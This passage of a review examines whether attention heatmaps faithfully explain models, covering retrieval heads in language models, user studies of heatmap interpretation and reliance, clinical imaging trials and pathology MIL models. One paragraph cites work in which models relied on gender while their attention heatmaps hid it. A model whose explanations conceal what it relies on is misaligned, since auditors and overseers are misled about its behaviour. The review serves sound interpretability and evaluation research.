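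*HeadMem* (2026) examined 16 retrieval heads, which find information earlier in a long text, in each of several language models. When a word from the question also appeared in the text, these heads put weight on the matching word in Qwen2.5, and on the word just after it in Llama and Mistral. Ablating them in Qwen2.5 did more harm than ablating any of the random sets of heads used for comparison. In Llama, the same was true of the top 64 heads.

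*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks attention heads by how much the information they take from the relevant passage raises the score of the correct answer. Unlike attention weights, this measure accounts for the size and sign of the value vectors. On most models, it identified the important heads better than a ranking based on attention alone. Ablating its top 50 heads reduced answer quality to nearly zero in most of the models, while ablating random heads had little effect.

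Other studies start from a head's output instead of its attention weights. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) copied the outputs of heads from one run of a model into another to find those responsible for repeating the right pronoun. Ablating 11 heads reduced accuracy to 0.16 in two OLMo models. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used both methods on a task that requires working out a rule. Changing the outputs of certain heads altered the answers in predictable ways, and ablating those heads quickly brought the probability of the correct answer down to zero. When control heads were ablated instead, the probability reached zero only after almost every head in the model had been removed.

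These results show that particular heads matter, but a head could matter without using the word it attends to. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests this on heads that appear to copy a name from earlier in the text, by replacing the value vector at the name's position with one for a different name. If a head only detects that some name is repeated, its contribution should stay the same, but if it copies the name, its contribution should switch to the new one. The researchers report that the contributions switched, so for these heads, a bright name on a heatmap does mark the source of what they pass on.

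Ablation results also depend on how researchers run the ablation. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examined a common method that zeroes values after the layer has mixed the outputs of its heads. On a copying task, the effects this method measured for individual heads had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from a corrected version, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads.

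An ordinary heatmap may not show the informative heads. Sixteen such heads would be less than 2% of the 1,024 in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, and in nearly half of that model's heads, most of the weight goes to the first token.

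## How people read heatmaps and what they conclude

An attention heatmap affects a decision only if someone looks at it and draws a conclusion. The reader has to judge how strong each colour is, form a belief about the model, and decide whether to accept its output. Researchers have studied all three steps, but most of their experiments used other kinds of highlighting, and few displayed attention weights.

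### What user studies measure

A claim that a heatmap "helps" can refer to quite different results, depending on what the participants did:

| Outcome | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Liking | Rate how helpful, clear or satisfying the display is |
| Trust | Say how much confidence they have in the model |
| Predicting the model | Say what it will answer, or whether it will be right |
| Catching errors | Reject wrong outputs while accepting correct ones |
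| Naming the responsible feature | Say which part of the input the output depended on |

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and a user accepts every output. The user may like the heatmap and trust the model, and can predict whether the model is right 80% of the time by always expecting it to be. But the user catches none of the 20 errors and may have no idea which words the outputs depended on. If the user alone would have been right in only 70 cases, accepting every output still raises the accuracy of the final decisions by ten percentage points, even if the heatmap did nothing except encourage acceptance.

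Medical studies usually measure the accuracy of these final decisions, which depends on both catching the AI's errors and following its correct advice. They call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting correct advice underreliance. Other researchers define reliance differently. For example, *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (2023) uses the word for delegating a task to an AI and calls following its answers compliance.

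### How the text changes the way colours look

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether the importance people perceive in a heatmap matches the importance it displays. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with each word on a red background. The intensity of the red was random, not based on attention weights or any other real explanation. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that judges sentiment.

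If people read heatmaps accurately, only the colour should affect these 7,500 ratings. Schuff and colleagues tested this without a separate control group, by fitting a statistical model that estimates the effect of each property of the text while holding the colour constant. They then repeated the study twice. The first repeat used 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. The second used 60 English-speaking participants and scores from integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients as the input changes gradually from a blank text to the real one.

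The table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect on perceived importance, apart from the strength of the colour itself.

| Property | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | yes | yes | yes |
| Length of the sentence | yes | yes | no |
| Number of sentences already seen | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | yes | no | yes |
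| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no |
| Frequency of the word | no | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |

Word length was the only property that mattered in all three studies. In the first, longer words seemed more important up to about eight letters, after which the effect reversed. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the initial rise comes from the larger coloured area behind a longer word. Words seemed less important in long sentences and more important if they were strongly positive or negative. Ratings also rose as participants worked through the sentences.

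These distortions were much smaller than the effect of colour. In the first study, going from the palest to the strongest red moved the ratings by about ten units on the statistical model's internal scale, while each of the other properties moved them by about one unit or less. In the German study, a word in all capitals gained 1.9 units over a lower-case word, but that estimate is imprecise (a standard error of almost 1). A long pale word is therefore unlikely to look more important than a short bright one, but these distortions could easily change which of two similarly coloured words looks more important.

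Participants' comments help explain the effects. Several people judged a colour by comparing it with the darkest one in the sentence, so they could read the same shade differently in different sentences. Some took a very pale red to mean that the model had ignored the word. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 and could not see why it would matter, "even though the AI coded it as red".

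The habit of discounting highlights on words that seem unimportant is a particular problem with attention heatmaps, which often highlight punctuation. The reader is right to discount a full stop if it is only an attention sink. But a model can also make real use of punctuation, and the reader will then miss it. In both cases the reader replaces part of what the heatmap shows with an opinion about which words ought to matter.

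The first two studies used random colours, so no word was responsible for a model's decision. They therefore measured whether people took in what the display showed, and could not measure whether people's beliefs about a model were correct.

### Colour scales and confidence

For image heatmaps, the designer also has to choose a colour scale. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested three scales on 455 crowdworkers, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. One scale runs from blue through white to red, Coolwarm is a softer version of it, and Cividis was designed for people with colour vision deficiencies. The heatmaps, none of which showed attention weights, came from Grad-CAM, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a classifier's score backwards through the network to the pixels.

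Each participant saw 16 images with heatmaps and judged whether the AI had classified the image correctly. Average accuracy was 51.4%, hardly better than guessing, and did not differ significantly between the colour scales. Yet participants' average confidence was 73%. They recognised 69.6% of the positive cases and 33.2% of the negative ones. If "positive" means that the AI was right, they accepted about two thirds of its errors.

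The colour scale did affect how the task felt. With all three colour scales, participants with a visual impairment reported less confidence, more effort and lower efficiency than those without. Labarta and colleagues measured the gaps with the rank-biserial correlation, which for efficiency was 0.25 with the blue-white-red scale, 0.52 with Cividis and 0.69 with Coolwarm. This means that if one person were drawn at random from each group, the person without an impairment would report higher efficiency about 63%, 76% and 85% of the time, respectively, counting ties as half.

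The scale designed for accessibility produced a larger gap than the ordinary blue-white-red one. But the impaired group was small and varied, and Labarta and colleagues suggest that the task may explain the poor accuracy. Because no group saw the images without heatmaps, the study can compare colour scales but can't show whether heatmaps made people better or worse at catching errors.

### Medical experts and attention weights

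Carvallo and colleagues tested real attention weights in their browser extension for medical research. Five medical experts each labelled 200 articles by type of study. They saw each abstract either as plain text or in one of the extension's three displays. After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the model's predicted probability had been.

The model was very accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.97, but the experts did not find its attention weights very helpful. Their ratings depended on the display and the type of article:

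| Type of article | Background colour | Darkness of letters | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad synthesis | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trial | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trial | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

The table includes only the displays for which the paper reports a significant difference. The predicted probability scored above 4 for every type of article, whichever display accompanied it. The experts thus preferred a single number to the coloured text, perhaps because they could see from the number how far to trust the suggested label instead of having to work that out from the colours.

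The medical experts preferred background colour, but people read bars more accurately. When Schuff and colleagues replaced colours with bars in their third study, word length no longer distorted the ratings. The experts liked bars least and found them the most frustrating (49.4 out of 100, against 27.8 for plain text and 30.3 for background colour).

Background colour also had the lowest score for mental demand, at 37.2 compared with 46.1 for plain text. But the experts thought they had performed best with plain text. With five experts and standard deviations of around 25 points, these differences are only suggestive. Carvallo and colleagues think familiarity with the usual interface may explain the good scores for plain text.

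All of these results concern liking and perceived workload. Carvallo and colleagues did not report whether the experts labelled more articles correctly with one display than another, or whether they caught the model's mistakes. The model was also so accurate that there were few mistakes to catch.

### Trust and predicting when a model will fail

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) uses "attention" for any map that highlights important parts of an image. Its classifier was VGG-16, a convolutional network without an attention step, and its maps came from five methods, including Grad-CAM, LIME and LRP. The experiment is therefore evidence about image heatmaps in general, rather than the direct test of attention weights that the title suggests.

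The 180 participants were students from a university's psychology pool with no background in machine learning. Akula and Zhu randomly assigned them to nine groups. One group saw photographs of birds with the classifier's predictions but no explanation. Five groups also saw heatmaps, each group from a different method. The remaining three saw other explanations, such as which concepts had influenced the prediction (TCAV) or what change to the image would have changed the prediction (counterfactual explanations).

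Afterwards, the participants said for which images they expected the classifier to be right. Akula and Zhu call the resulting scores justified trust:

justified positive trust = share of the classifier's correct predictions that the participant expected to be correct

justified negative trust = share of its wrong predictions that the participant expected to be wrong

A participant who always expects success has a positive trust of 100% and a negative trust of 0%. Akula and Zhu add the two scores to get a measure they call reliance. Despite their names, all three scores measure how well people predict the model's successes and failures, and someone can score well while having little confidence in the model.

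The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations on any of these scores. The groups with concepts and counterfactuals did significantly better. This fits Shitole and colleagues' earlier finding that students who saw a single heatmap were hardly better than chance at predicting a classifier's confidence. But each group had only about 20 people, so Akula and Zhu could have missed a moderate benefit.

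In another test, participants compared the reliability of three networks of increasing quality, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They saw only images that all three had classified correctly, so they could not use the predictions to tell the networks apart. Heatmaps again helped no more than giving no explanation, while the other three kinds of explanation all helped.

Participants also rated the heatmaps as less useful than the other explanations, giving them between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the others. Akula and Zhu conclude that attention cannot be used as an explanation, but that is too broad a conclusion for a study that did not include attention weights. Their results do show that people can see which parts of an image a heatmap marks as important and still not know when the classifier will fail.

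### Why a placebo explanation is the right control

A heatmap can make a system look transparent, or make people spend longer on a case, even if its colours contain no information about the model. Researchers who compare a heatmap with no heatmap measure these effects together with the effect of the information. Taking any pill can similarly change how patients feel, so the control group in a drug trial often takes one without the active ingredient.

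A placebo explanation looks like the real one but has no connection to the model, so any difference between people shown real explanations and people shown placebos must come from the content. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used this design with 796 crowdworkers. In each of ten trials, participants saw explanations of two models that predict the price of New York Airbnb listings and chose the one they thought would be more accurate. One model had learned from New York listings and the other, which was less accurate on this task, from Los Angeles listings.

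The explanations were bar charts showing the importance of features such as the number of bedrooms. They did not show attention weights. Some participants saw importance scores from SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Others saw the learned constants of two simple linear models, ridge and lasso, and the placebo group saw random numbers. The researchers used two versions of the data, a dense one with 19 features and a sparse one with eight more, many of them yes-or-no entries. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

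| Data | Random (placebo) | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 49.5 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| Sparse | 60.2 | 69.5 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Both | 54.8 | 61.6 | 54.2 | 50.9 |

With sparse data, people shown charts of random numbers still chose the better model 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that they picked the model with the lower error on the screen, despite instructions not to. That strategy gives the right answer in six of ten trials with the sparse data and five of ten with the dense data, which is close to participants' accuracy in both conditions.

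Without the placebo, SHAP's 69.5% would look like a gain of 19.5 percentage points over guessing, but its gain over the placebo is 9.3 points. On the same data, the ridge explanations did 13.5 points worse than random numbers, so real importance scores may sometimes distract people from a better clue. Over both versions of the data, only SHAP beat the placebo.

These participants were not experts, and choosing between two models is different from deciding whether to accept a single output. But the same control would work for attention heatmaps. Researchers could shuffle the weights among the words of a text, so that the colours are equally bright but no longer match the positions the model weighted. A shuffled heatmap may highlight odd words, so some participants might notice and ignore it. A stricter placebo would highlight words that look sensible but have nothing to do with the model's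 computation. If users did equally well with that, the real heatmap would have helped them only by being plausible.

A placebo comparison cannot show whether people would be better off with no explanation, because both groups see one. A study meant to guide interface design therefore also needs a group that sees no explanation.

### Brain scans, where annotations helped

The most encouraging results for visual explanations come from *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees reviewed head CT scans from 50 patients for bleeding inside the skull. Each participant reviewed every case three times, in separate sessions and random order: without AI, with the AI's prediction alone, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan.

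The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice. They also improved diagnoses and confidence, especially in difficult cases where the patient had a bleed. Underreliance did more harm overall than overreliance. In *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, a report on the version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Yesil (2026) says that 50 of the participants were expert radiologists and that the AI's advice was correct in 80% of cases.

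The AI's advice was right in 40 of the 50 cases and wrong in 10, so participants had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. This proportion affects which kind of mistake is more common. Someone who rejected 15% of the correct advice and accepted 40% of the wrong advice would make six mistakes of the first kind and four of the second. With a less accurate AI, the second kind could easily outnumber the first.

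Yesil reports that when the annotated advice was correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). At that ratio, a clinician who would be right 75% of the time alone would be right about 85% of the time. Because the comparison is with no AI, the figure includes the benefit of the prediction itself. It also leaves out the cases in which the advice was wrong.

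Participants, particularly novices, rated annotated advice as slightly more useful than the prediction alone. The annotated advice did not save them significant time compared with working without AI. Yesil attributes this to the effort of checking the marked areas.

That effort may be the reason the annotations worked. A head scan has many slices, and a small bleed is easy to miss. Once an annotation marks the spot, a clinician can check the scan there for blood. The annotation doesn't have to be faithful, since it would be just as useful if the AI had based its prediction on something else. Neither account describes the annotations as attention weights, so the study supports marking suspected bleeds more than it supports attention heatmaps.

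*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, an earlier study of chest images by some of the same researchers, found that correct annotated advice helped physicians who were not radiologists. It also cites research in which explanations made people trust and rely on advice more, even when the advice was wrong.

### Skin disease, where expertise made the difference

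In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other universities that tested several ways of explaining an AI's diagnoses of skin disease. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), people without medical training judged whether moles were cancerous, and clinicians listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions, both with and without AI. The AI's prediction and confidence appeared either alone or with similar images, a heatmap of influential regions, or an explanation written by a language model. HospiMedica does not say whether the heatmaps used attention weights.

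All the explanations made the lay participants more accurate, but mainly because these participants tended to defer to the AI. A user who accepts every output makes better decisions as long as the model is better than they are, but doesn't notice its errors. The written explanations were especially persuasive and raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong.

Clinicians resisted wrong advice more often, and they did best with the prediction alone. The apparent conflict with the brain scan study may come from the difference between the tasks. A photograph of a skin condition usually shows the relevant area plainly, so a heatmap may tell a dermatologist nothing new about where to look, whereas finding the relevant area in a CT scan can take most of the effort.

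People relied more on the AI if they saw an explanation before rather than after forming their own view. This could be harmful in cases where people did better than the AI, such as images with unusual features or unrelated objects.

A smaller study suggests that averages can hide large differences between users. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten sonographers to estimate how far along pregnancies were from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The researchers then added explanations based on prototypes, which are example images that the model uses for comparison. These raised the sonographers' confidence but not their trust or reliance. Some sonographers did worse with the explanations than without, so the increase in confidence didn't show that the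 explanations helped.

### Naming the feature behind an output

The medical studies did not test whether participants could tell what the AI's output depended on. A clinician can find a bleed without knowing this, but an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know it. To score an auditor's answers, researchers have to know which features the model uses, for example because they trained it on data in which one feature is especially informative. They also need cases in which the heatmap misrepresents what the model relies on, since otherwise a participant who names the brightest word will always be right. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment of this kind in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. The models relied on gender, but their attention heatmaps left the gendered words unmarked, and three participants saw no influence of gender in the predictions.

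## Attention heatmaps on pathology slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue, and many AI models now classify digital scans of these slices. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) describes attention heatmaps as the most common way to explain such models. The specialists who read these maps can recognise a tumour in any region a map highlights. They use the maps to check that a model relies on disease and not on a stain or a pen mark, and researchers use them to look for new signs of disease.

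### One label for thousands of tiles

A scan of a whole slide can contain billions of pixels, too many for an ordinary image classifier, so software cuts the tissue into thousands of square tiles, often 256 pixels wide. Paying pathologists to label every tile would cost too much, so developers usually have only one label for the whole slide, such as "tumour" or "normal". Training on such labels is called multiple instance learning (MIL). In classical MIL, a slide is positive if at least one of its tiles is positive, but the labels don't identify which tiles are positive.

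Ilse, Tomczak and Welling proposed attention-based MIL in 2018. A network turns each tile m into a vector h_m, and the model then computes an attention weight for each tile, a weighted sum and a prediction:

a_m = exp(w·tanh(V·h_m)) / Σ_j exp(w·tanh(V·h_j))

Z = Σ_m a_m·h_m

ŷ = ρ(Z)

Training sets w, V and the classifier ρ, which is often a single linear layer but can be a small nonlinear network. In this basic design, each vector depends only on its own tile, so a bright tile cannot stand in for a neighbour the way "was" stood in for "waste". This can happen in newer versions that first pass the tiles through a transformer.

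The software draws the map by colouring each tile's place on the slide according to its weight. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 within each slide, as Nexar's software does for driving videos. In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026), a function in the model limits each attention score to between 0 and 1 before the softmax. The largest weight on a slide is therefore always less than e (about 2.7) times the smallest, but a rescaled map would still run from the coldest colour to the hottest.

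### Agreement with a pathologist's outline

Researchers often support a heatmap by showing that it matches what a pathologist would mark. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) places a lung cancer slide's heatmap beside a pathologist's outline of the tumour. *Spatial Blindness* calls its maps "pathology-reviewed evidence" because pathologists confirmed that the bright areas were consistent with tumour. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a paper of recommendations, lists "highlights decision-driving patches" as a strength of attention.

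Other papers measure the overlap between a model's top tiles and the tumour. In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) report that 87.1% of their model's top 20 tiles lay inside the tumour on CAMELYON16, a public set of 399 lymph node slides, some containing breast cancer that has spread. The figure was 85.3% on PANDA's prostate slides.

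Overlap makes a map plausible, but it doesn't test whether the map is faithful to the model, because the comparison doesn't use the model's output. Suppose a hospital marks its tumour slides with a pen and a model learns to detect the ink. A faithful map would highlight the ink and fail the comparison, while a map that highlighted the tumour would pass and hide the fault. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, in which experts interpret a map to fit their expectations whether or not it reflects the model.

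A model can also classify slides accurately when its attention overlaps poorly with the tumour, so a poor overlap score does not mean that the model missed the tumour. In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) compared several models on CAMELYON16 and measured how well attention ranked tumour tiles above other tiles, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Standard attention-based MIL scored 93.2, while TransMIL, a transformer, scored 28.2. TransMIL still classified the slides better, with an AUC of 99.9 against 98.7. (The AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a model rates a random positive slide above a random negative one.)

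For many tasks, there is no outline to compare the heatmap with. Models now predict gene mutations and survival from tissue, and pathologists often don't know which regions should matter for these predictions.

### What the classifier does after the sum

If the classifier is linear, each tile contributes its attention weight multiplied by its own score, as each word does in the film review examples. A tile's effect in a nonlinear classifier also depends on what the other tiles contain. Sun and colleagues warn that nonlinear steps in MIL networks allow tiles with low attention to contribute substantially to the prediction.

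Suppose that a disease is present only when two types of cell occur together, and that each tile's vector records how strongly it shows each type:

| Tile | Weight | Cell type 1 | Cell type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.05 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Suppose the classifier uses only the smaller of the two sums, with ŷ = σ(40·min(Z_1, Z_2) − 4), which a small neural network can compute. The output is σ(4), or 0.98. If tile A showed its cell type half as strongly and the weights stayed the same, the first sum would fall to 0.40 and the output would not change. If tile B did instead, the second sum would fall to 0.10 and the output would drop to 0.50. Yet the heatmap shows A as by far the brightest tile and B as darker than C, which contains neither cell type.

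The direction of a tile's effect can change too. If the label is positive when exactly one of the two cell types is present, a tile with type 2 supports a positive label on a slide without type 1 and counts against it on a slide with type 1, yet the tile may have the same colour on both heatmaps.

Attention weights add up to 1 on every slide, so some tiles can look bright even when the slide shows no disease. In an example from *xMIL* (2024), attention did not explain a negative prediction. In *Symb-xMIL* (2026), Luo, Hense and colleagues argue that heatmaps in general do not show how a model combines evidence from different regions. Their method instead measures how closely the model's behaviour matches human-readable decision rules.

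### Tests with known answers

In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) built artificial data in which they knew which items mattered. Each example was a set of 250 items: random points, images of handwritten digits, or protein measurements from single breast cancer cells. The label followed one of three rules. Under the basic rule, a set was positive if it contained an important type of item. The AND rule required both of two types, and the XOR rule required exactly one of the two.

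Haab and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of the five best model designs for every task, changing only the random seed. They scored each copy by the chance that an important item received a larger weight than an unimportant one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and they counted maps below about 0.65 as poor. They also averaged the attention weights of 20 models with different designs.

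| Data | Rule | Mean score | Poor maps, single models | Poor maps, average of 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | Basic | 0.75 | 5.3% | 0% |
| Random points | AND | 0.59 | 69.3% | 15.3% |
| Random points | XOR | 0.72 | 42.3% | 0% |
| Digits | Basic | 0.80 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 11.3% | 0% |
| Cells | Basic | 0.76 | 6.0% | 0% |
| Cells | AND | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0% |
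| Cells | XOR | 0.77 | 10.7% | 0% |

Most maps were informative, but poor ones were more common when the label depended on a combination of items. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its map, with a correlation of 0.12 or less between the two in seven of the nine tasks. With random points and the basic rule, every copy of the best designs reached 100% accuracy, yet in one design the scores of the best and worst maps differed by 0.74.

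A poor score here does not prove that a map was unfaithful. About half of the items in the basic task were important, so a model could classify a set correctly by using a few of them, or by weighting all items almost equally. Its map would then identify the important items poorly but could still correctly show what the model used. Averaging 20 maps helps a researcher find the important items but does not explain any one model's decision.

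Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, came closer to testing faithfulness. They added the words "Clever Hans", a blur or a red pen line to tiles in CAMELYON16 slides. They altered only slides with cancer, so a model could learn to use the alterations as a shortcut. In one series of experiments, they altered every cancer slide and varied the share of its tiles that they changed. In the other, they varied the share of cancer slides that they altered, and changed half the tiles in each of those slides.

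The models generally classified better as the number of marks grew, which confirms that they used the shortcut. Albuquerque and colleagues then selected the test slides on which adding the marks changed the prediction, since the prediction on those slides depended on the marks. They counted a tile as highlighted if it was among the 20% with the most attention. A map passed if marked tiles made up a larger share of the highlighted tiles than of all tiles on the slide.

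The maps generally pointed to the marked tiles, and did so more often as the marks became more common. When few slides had marks, the maps passed much more often for the added words than for the blur or the pen line. A rare shortcut, the kind a developer is most likely to overlook, could therefore go unnoticed depending on what it looks like. The passing standard is also low. If half of a slide's tiles have a pen line, a map passes when 51% of its highlighted tiles do, and a pathologist might not notice any pattern in it.

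### Removing tiles from real slides

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues tested maps on real slides without needing to know the right answer. Because a MIL model accepts any number of tiles, they could delete tiles without having to fill the gaps with something artificial. They sorted each slide's tiles by heatmap score, divided them into 100 groups and removed one group after another, recording the output each time. They did this once from the lowest score up and once from the highest score down. The faithfulness score is the difference between the areas under the two curves:

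faithfulness = area (lowest scores removed first) − area (highest scores removed first)

If a map ranks the tiles well, the output stays high for a long time in the first case and falls quickly in the second. A random ranking scores about 0.

They compared six kinds of heatmap and a random ranking in 60 combinations of ten datasets, two networks for encoding tiles and three MIL designs. The simplest alternative to attention, called Single, gives the model one tile at a time and uses the prediction as that tile's score. It had the best average rank, 1.8 out of 7, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with 2.1 and integrated gradients with 2.8. Attention and two simpler gradient methods had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9, and in several settings attention hardly differed from the random ranking. Attention did better in classification than in predicting survival or a continuous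 value.

An independent biological check supported the same conclusion. The researchers had measurements of gene activity at each location on four breast cancer slides, but they trained models only on totals for larger regions. Attention maps matched the local measurements less well than the other three methods did. For one gene, those three methods reached correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides.

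Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues recommend LRP for transformers and Single for most other MIL models, but advise developers to test several methods for each application. They acknowledge that neither their heatmaps nor their test captures interactions between tiles. In the example with two cell types, Single would give tiles A, B and C the same score, since none of them shows both types on its own.

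*ReaMIL* (2026) measures how few tiles are enough for a diagnosis by adding diagnostic tiles step by step and recording how quickly the model's confidence rises. Unlike an ordinary heatmap, this can reveal when the brightest tiles alone do not support the diagnosis.

### Changing the model

Other researchers redesign the model so that its explanation follows from how it computes the prediction. In Sun and colleagues' model, attention selects a fixed number of tiles, and the final prediction uses only those. The model computes a weighted sum of how strongly the tiles match a set of concepts and passes it through the function σ, so the user can see how much each concept contributed. Its accuracy was above 0.9 on both CAMELYON16 and PANDA. The explanation still depends on recognising the concepts correctly. In early trials the software matched fat cells with "fibrous tissue", so the researchers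 had a pathologist remove concepts that did not fit the images.

CAR-MIL keeps the usual design but adds a second attention step during training. Both steps use the same tile vectors and the same classifier. The second has to produce a different prediction while keeping its attention scores close to those of the first. Training minimises

L = L_class + α·L_diff + λ·D(u, u′)

L_class is the ordinary classification error of the first step. L_diff is small when the first step supports the correct class much more than the second does. D measures the distance between the two sets of attention scores, u and u′. α and λ set the balance between the terms. The first map is meant to show evidence for the prediction, and the second to show evidence against it.

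Chraki and colleagues tested this on sets of digit images, where they knew which images supported or contradicted the label. In "adjacent pairs", a set is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. In "four bags", the class depends on whether an 8, a 9, both or neither is present. The scores measure how well each method ranked the relevant images, out of 100.

| Method | Adjacent pairs, evidence for | Adjacent pairs, for and against | Four bags, evidence for | Four bags, for and against |
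|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 76.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Single, on the standard model | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| CAR-MIL | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

The largest gains over standard attention are in the columns that include evidence against the label. For standard attention, the researchers treated the least attended images as that evidence, so much of the gain may come from just having a second map. In "four bags", CAR-MIL's first map was no better than standard attention at finding supporting evidence, and applying Single to an unmodified model did about as well as CAR-MIL overall.

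On five sets of real slides, CAR-MIL classified about as well as other models or better. Removing its top-ranked tiles steadily reduced the model's confidence, whereas with standard attention the confidence did not always fall. In this test, CAR-MIL's tiles were ranked by the difference between its two sets of attention scores, so the result is stronger evidence for showing users that difference than for showing them the first map alone.

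### Testing whether a bright tile is abnormal

Hashimoto and colleagues add a statistical test to the map. For each tile with high attention, their software finds the three most similar tiles from normal slides and picks the most central of them as a reference. It then measures the distance between the tile's feature vector x and the reference vector x_ref, relative to the noise σ in the data:

T = ‖x − x_ref‖ / (√2·σ)

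An ordinary significance test would be invalid because the software used the same data to choose both the tile and the reference. The researchers use selective inference, which considers only cases that would have led to the same choices and calculates how often chance alone would produce such a large distance. In simulations with a very strict attention threshold, a test that ignored the selection produced far too many false alarms, while the corrected test kept the rate near the intended 5%.

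On CAMELYON16, the test found that 3.7% of 297 high-attention tiles from normal slides differed significantly from normal tissue, compared with 57.0% of 1,962 from slides with large tumours. The other 43% of tiles from the tumour slides showed no clear difference, though some may still contain tumour that the test was too weak to detect.

Such a test could stop a pathologist from reading meaning into a bright patch of ordinary tissue. But the test does not use the classifier's output, so it cannot show whether a tile influenced the prediction. A tile with a pen mark might well differ significantly from normal tissue, and an ordinary-looking tile might still have affected the output.

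### Editing the tissue on a whole slide

In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) generate altered versions of a slide to find out which edits to the tissue would change the prediction. Their software first learned a set of recurring visual patterns from 141 million tiles. To turn a "normal" prediction into "tumour", it chooses the pattern most associated with tumour slides and shifts the vectors of the highest-attention tiles towards it. An image generator then draws the new tissue, blending each edit into its surroundings. Finally, the original model classifies the edited slide.

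Qin and colleagues tested nine such changes on 134 slides, and the share of tissue they had to edit varied widely. For colorectal tissue, editing about 6% of the tiles raised the predicted probability of tumour to nearly 1. For head and neck cancers, they had to edit half of the tiles to change the prediction from "no papillomavirus" to "papillomavirus", and the probability reached only about 0.7 when they had edited all of them.

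Six pathologists judged 30 cases, with two judging each case, and didn't know which method had produced each image. In 55 of the 60 judgements, they rated SCALE's images as more plausible than those from either of two simpler editing methods with similar components. In 58, they found that the edited image fitted the intended diagnosis better than the original.

Qin and colleagues cite Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues to support the view that attention shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. The removal tests cast doubt on even the first part of that view, because attention often failed to identify the tiles that mattered. This also affects SCALE, which uses attention to choose both the pattern and the tiles to edit. However, in all nine tasks, editing the tiles with the most attention changed the prediction at least as much as editing the same number of random tiles.

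A pathologist can examine specific changes in the edited slides, such as disordered glands where the original had regular ones. If the prediction changes, the model responds to the edits, but the generator may have altered more than the intended pattern. Editing the same tiles towards an unrelated pattern would help to separate the effect of the intended pattern from the effect of other alterations. Even then, a model that responds to realistic tumour tissue may also respond to pen marks, so an edit that changes the prediction does not rule out a shortcut.

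## Testing a heatmap before showing it to users

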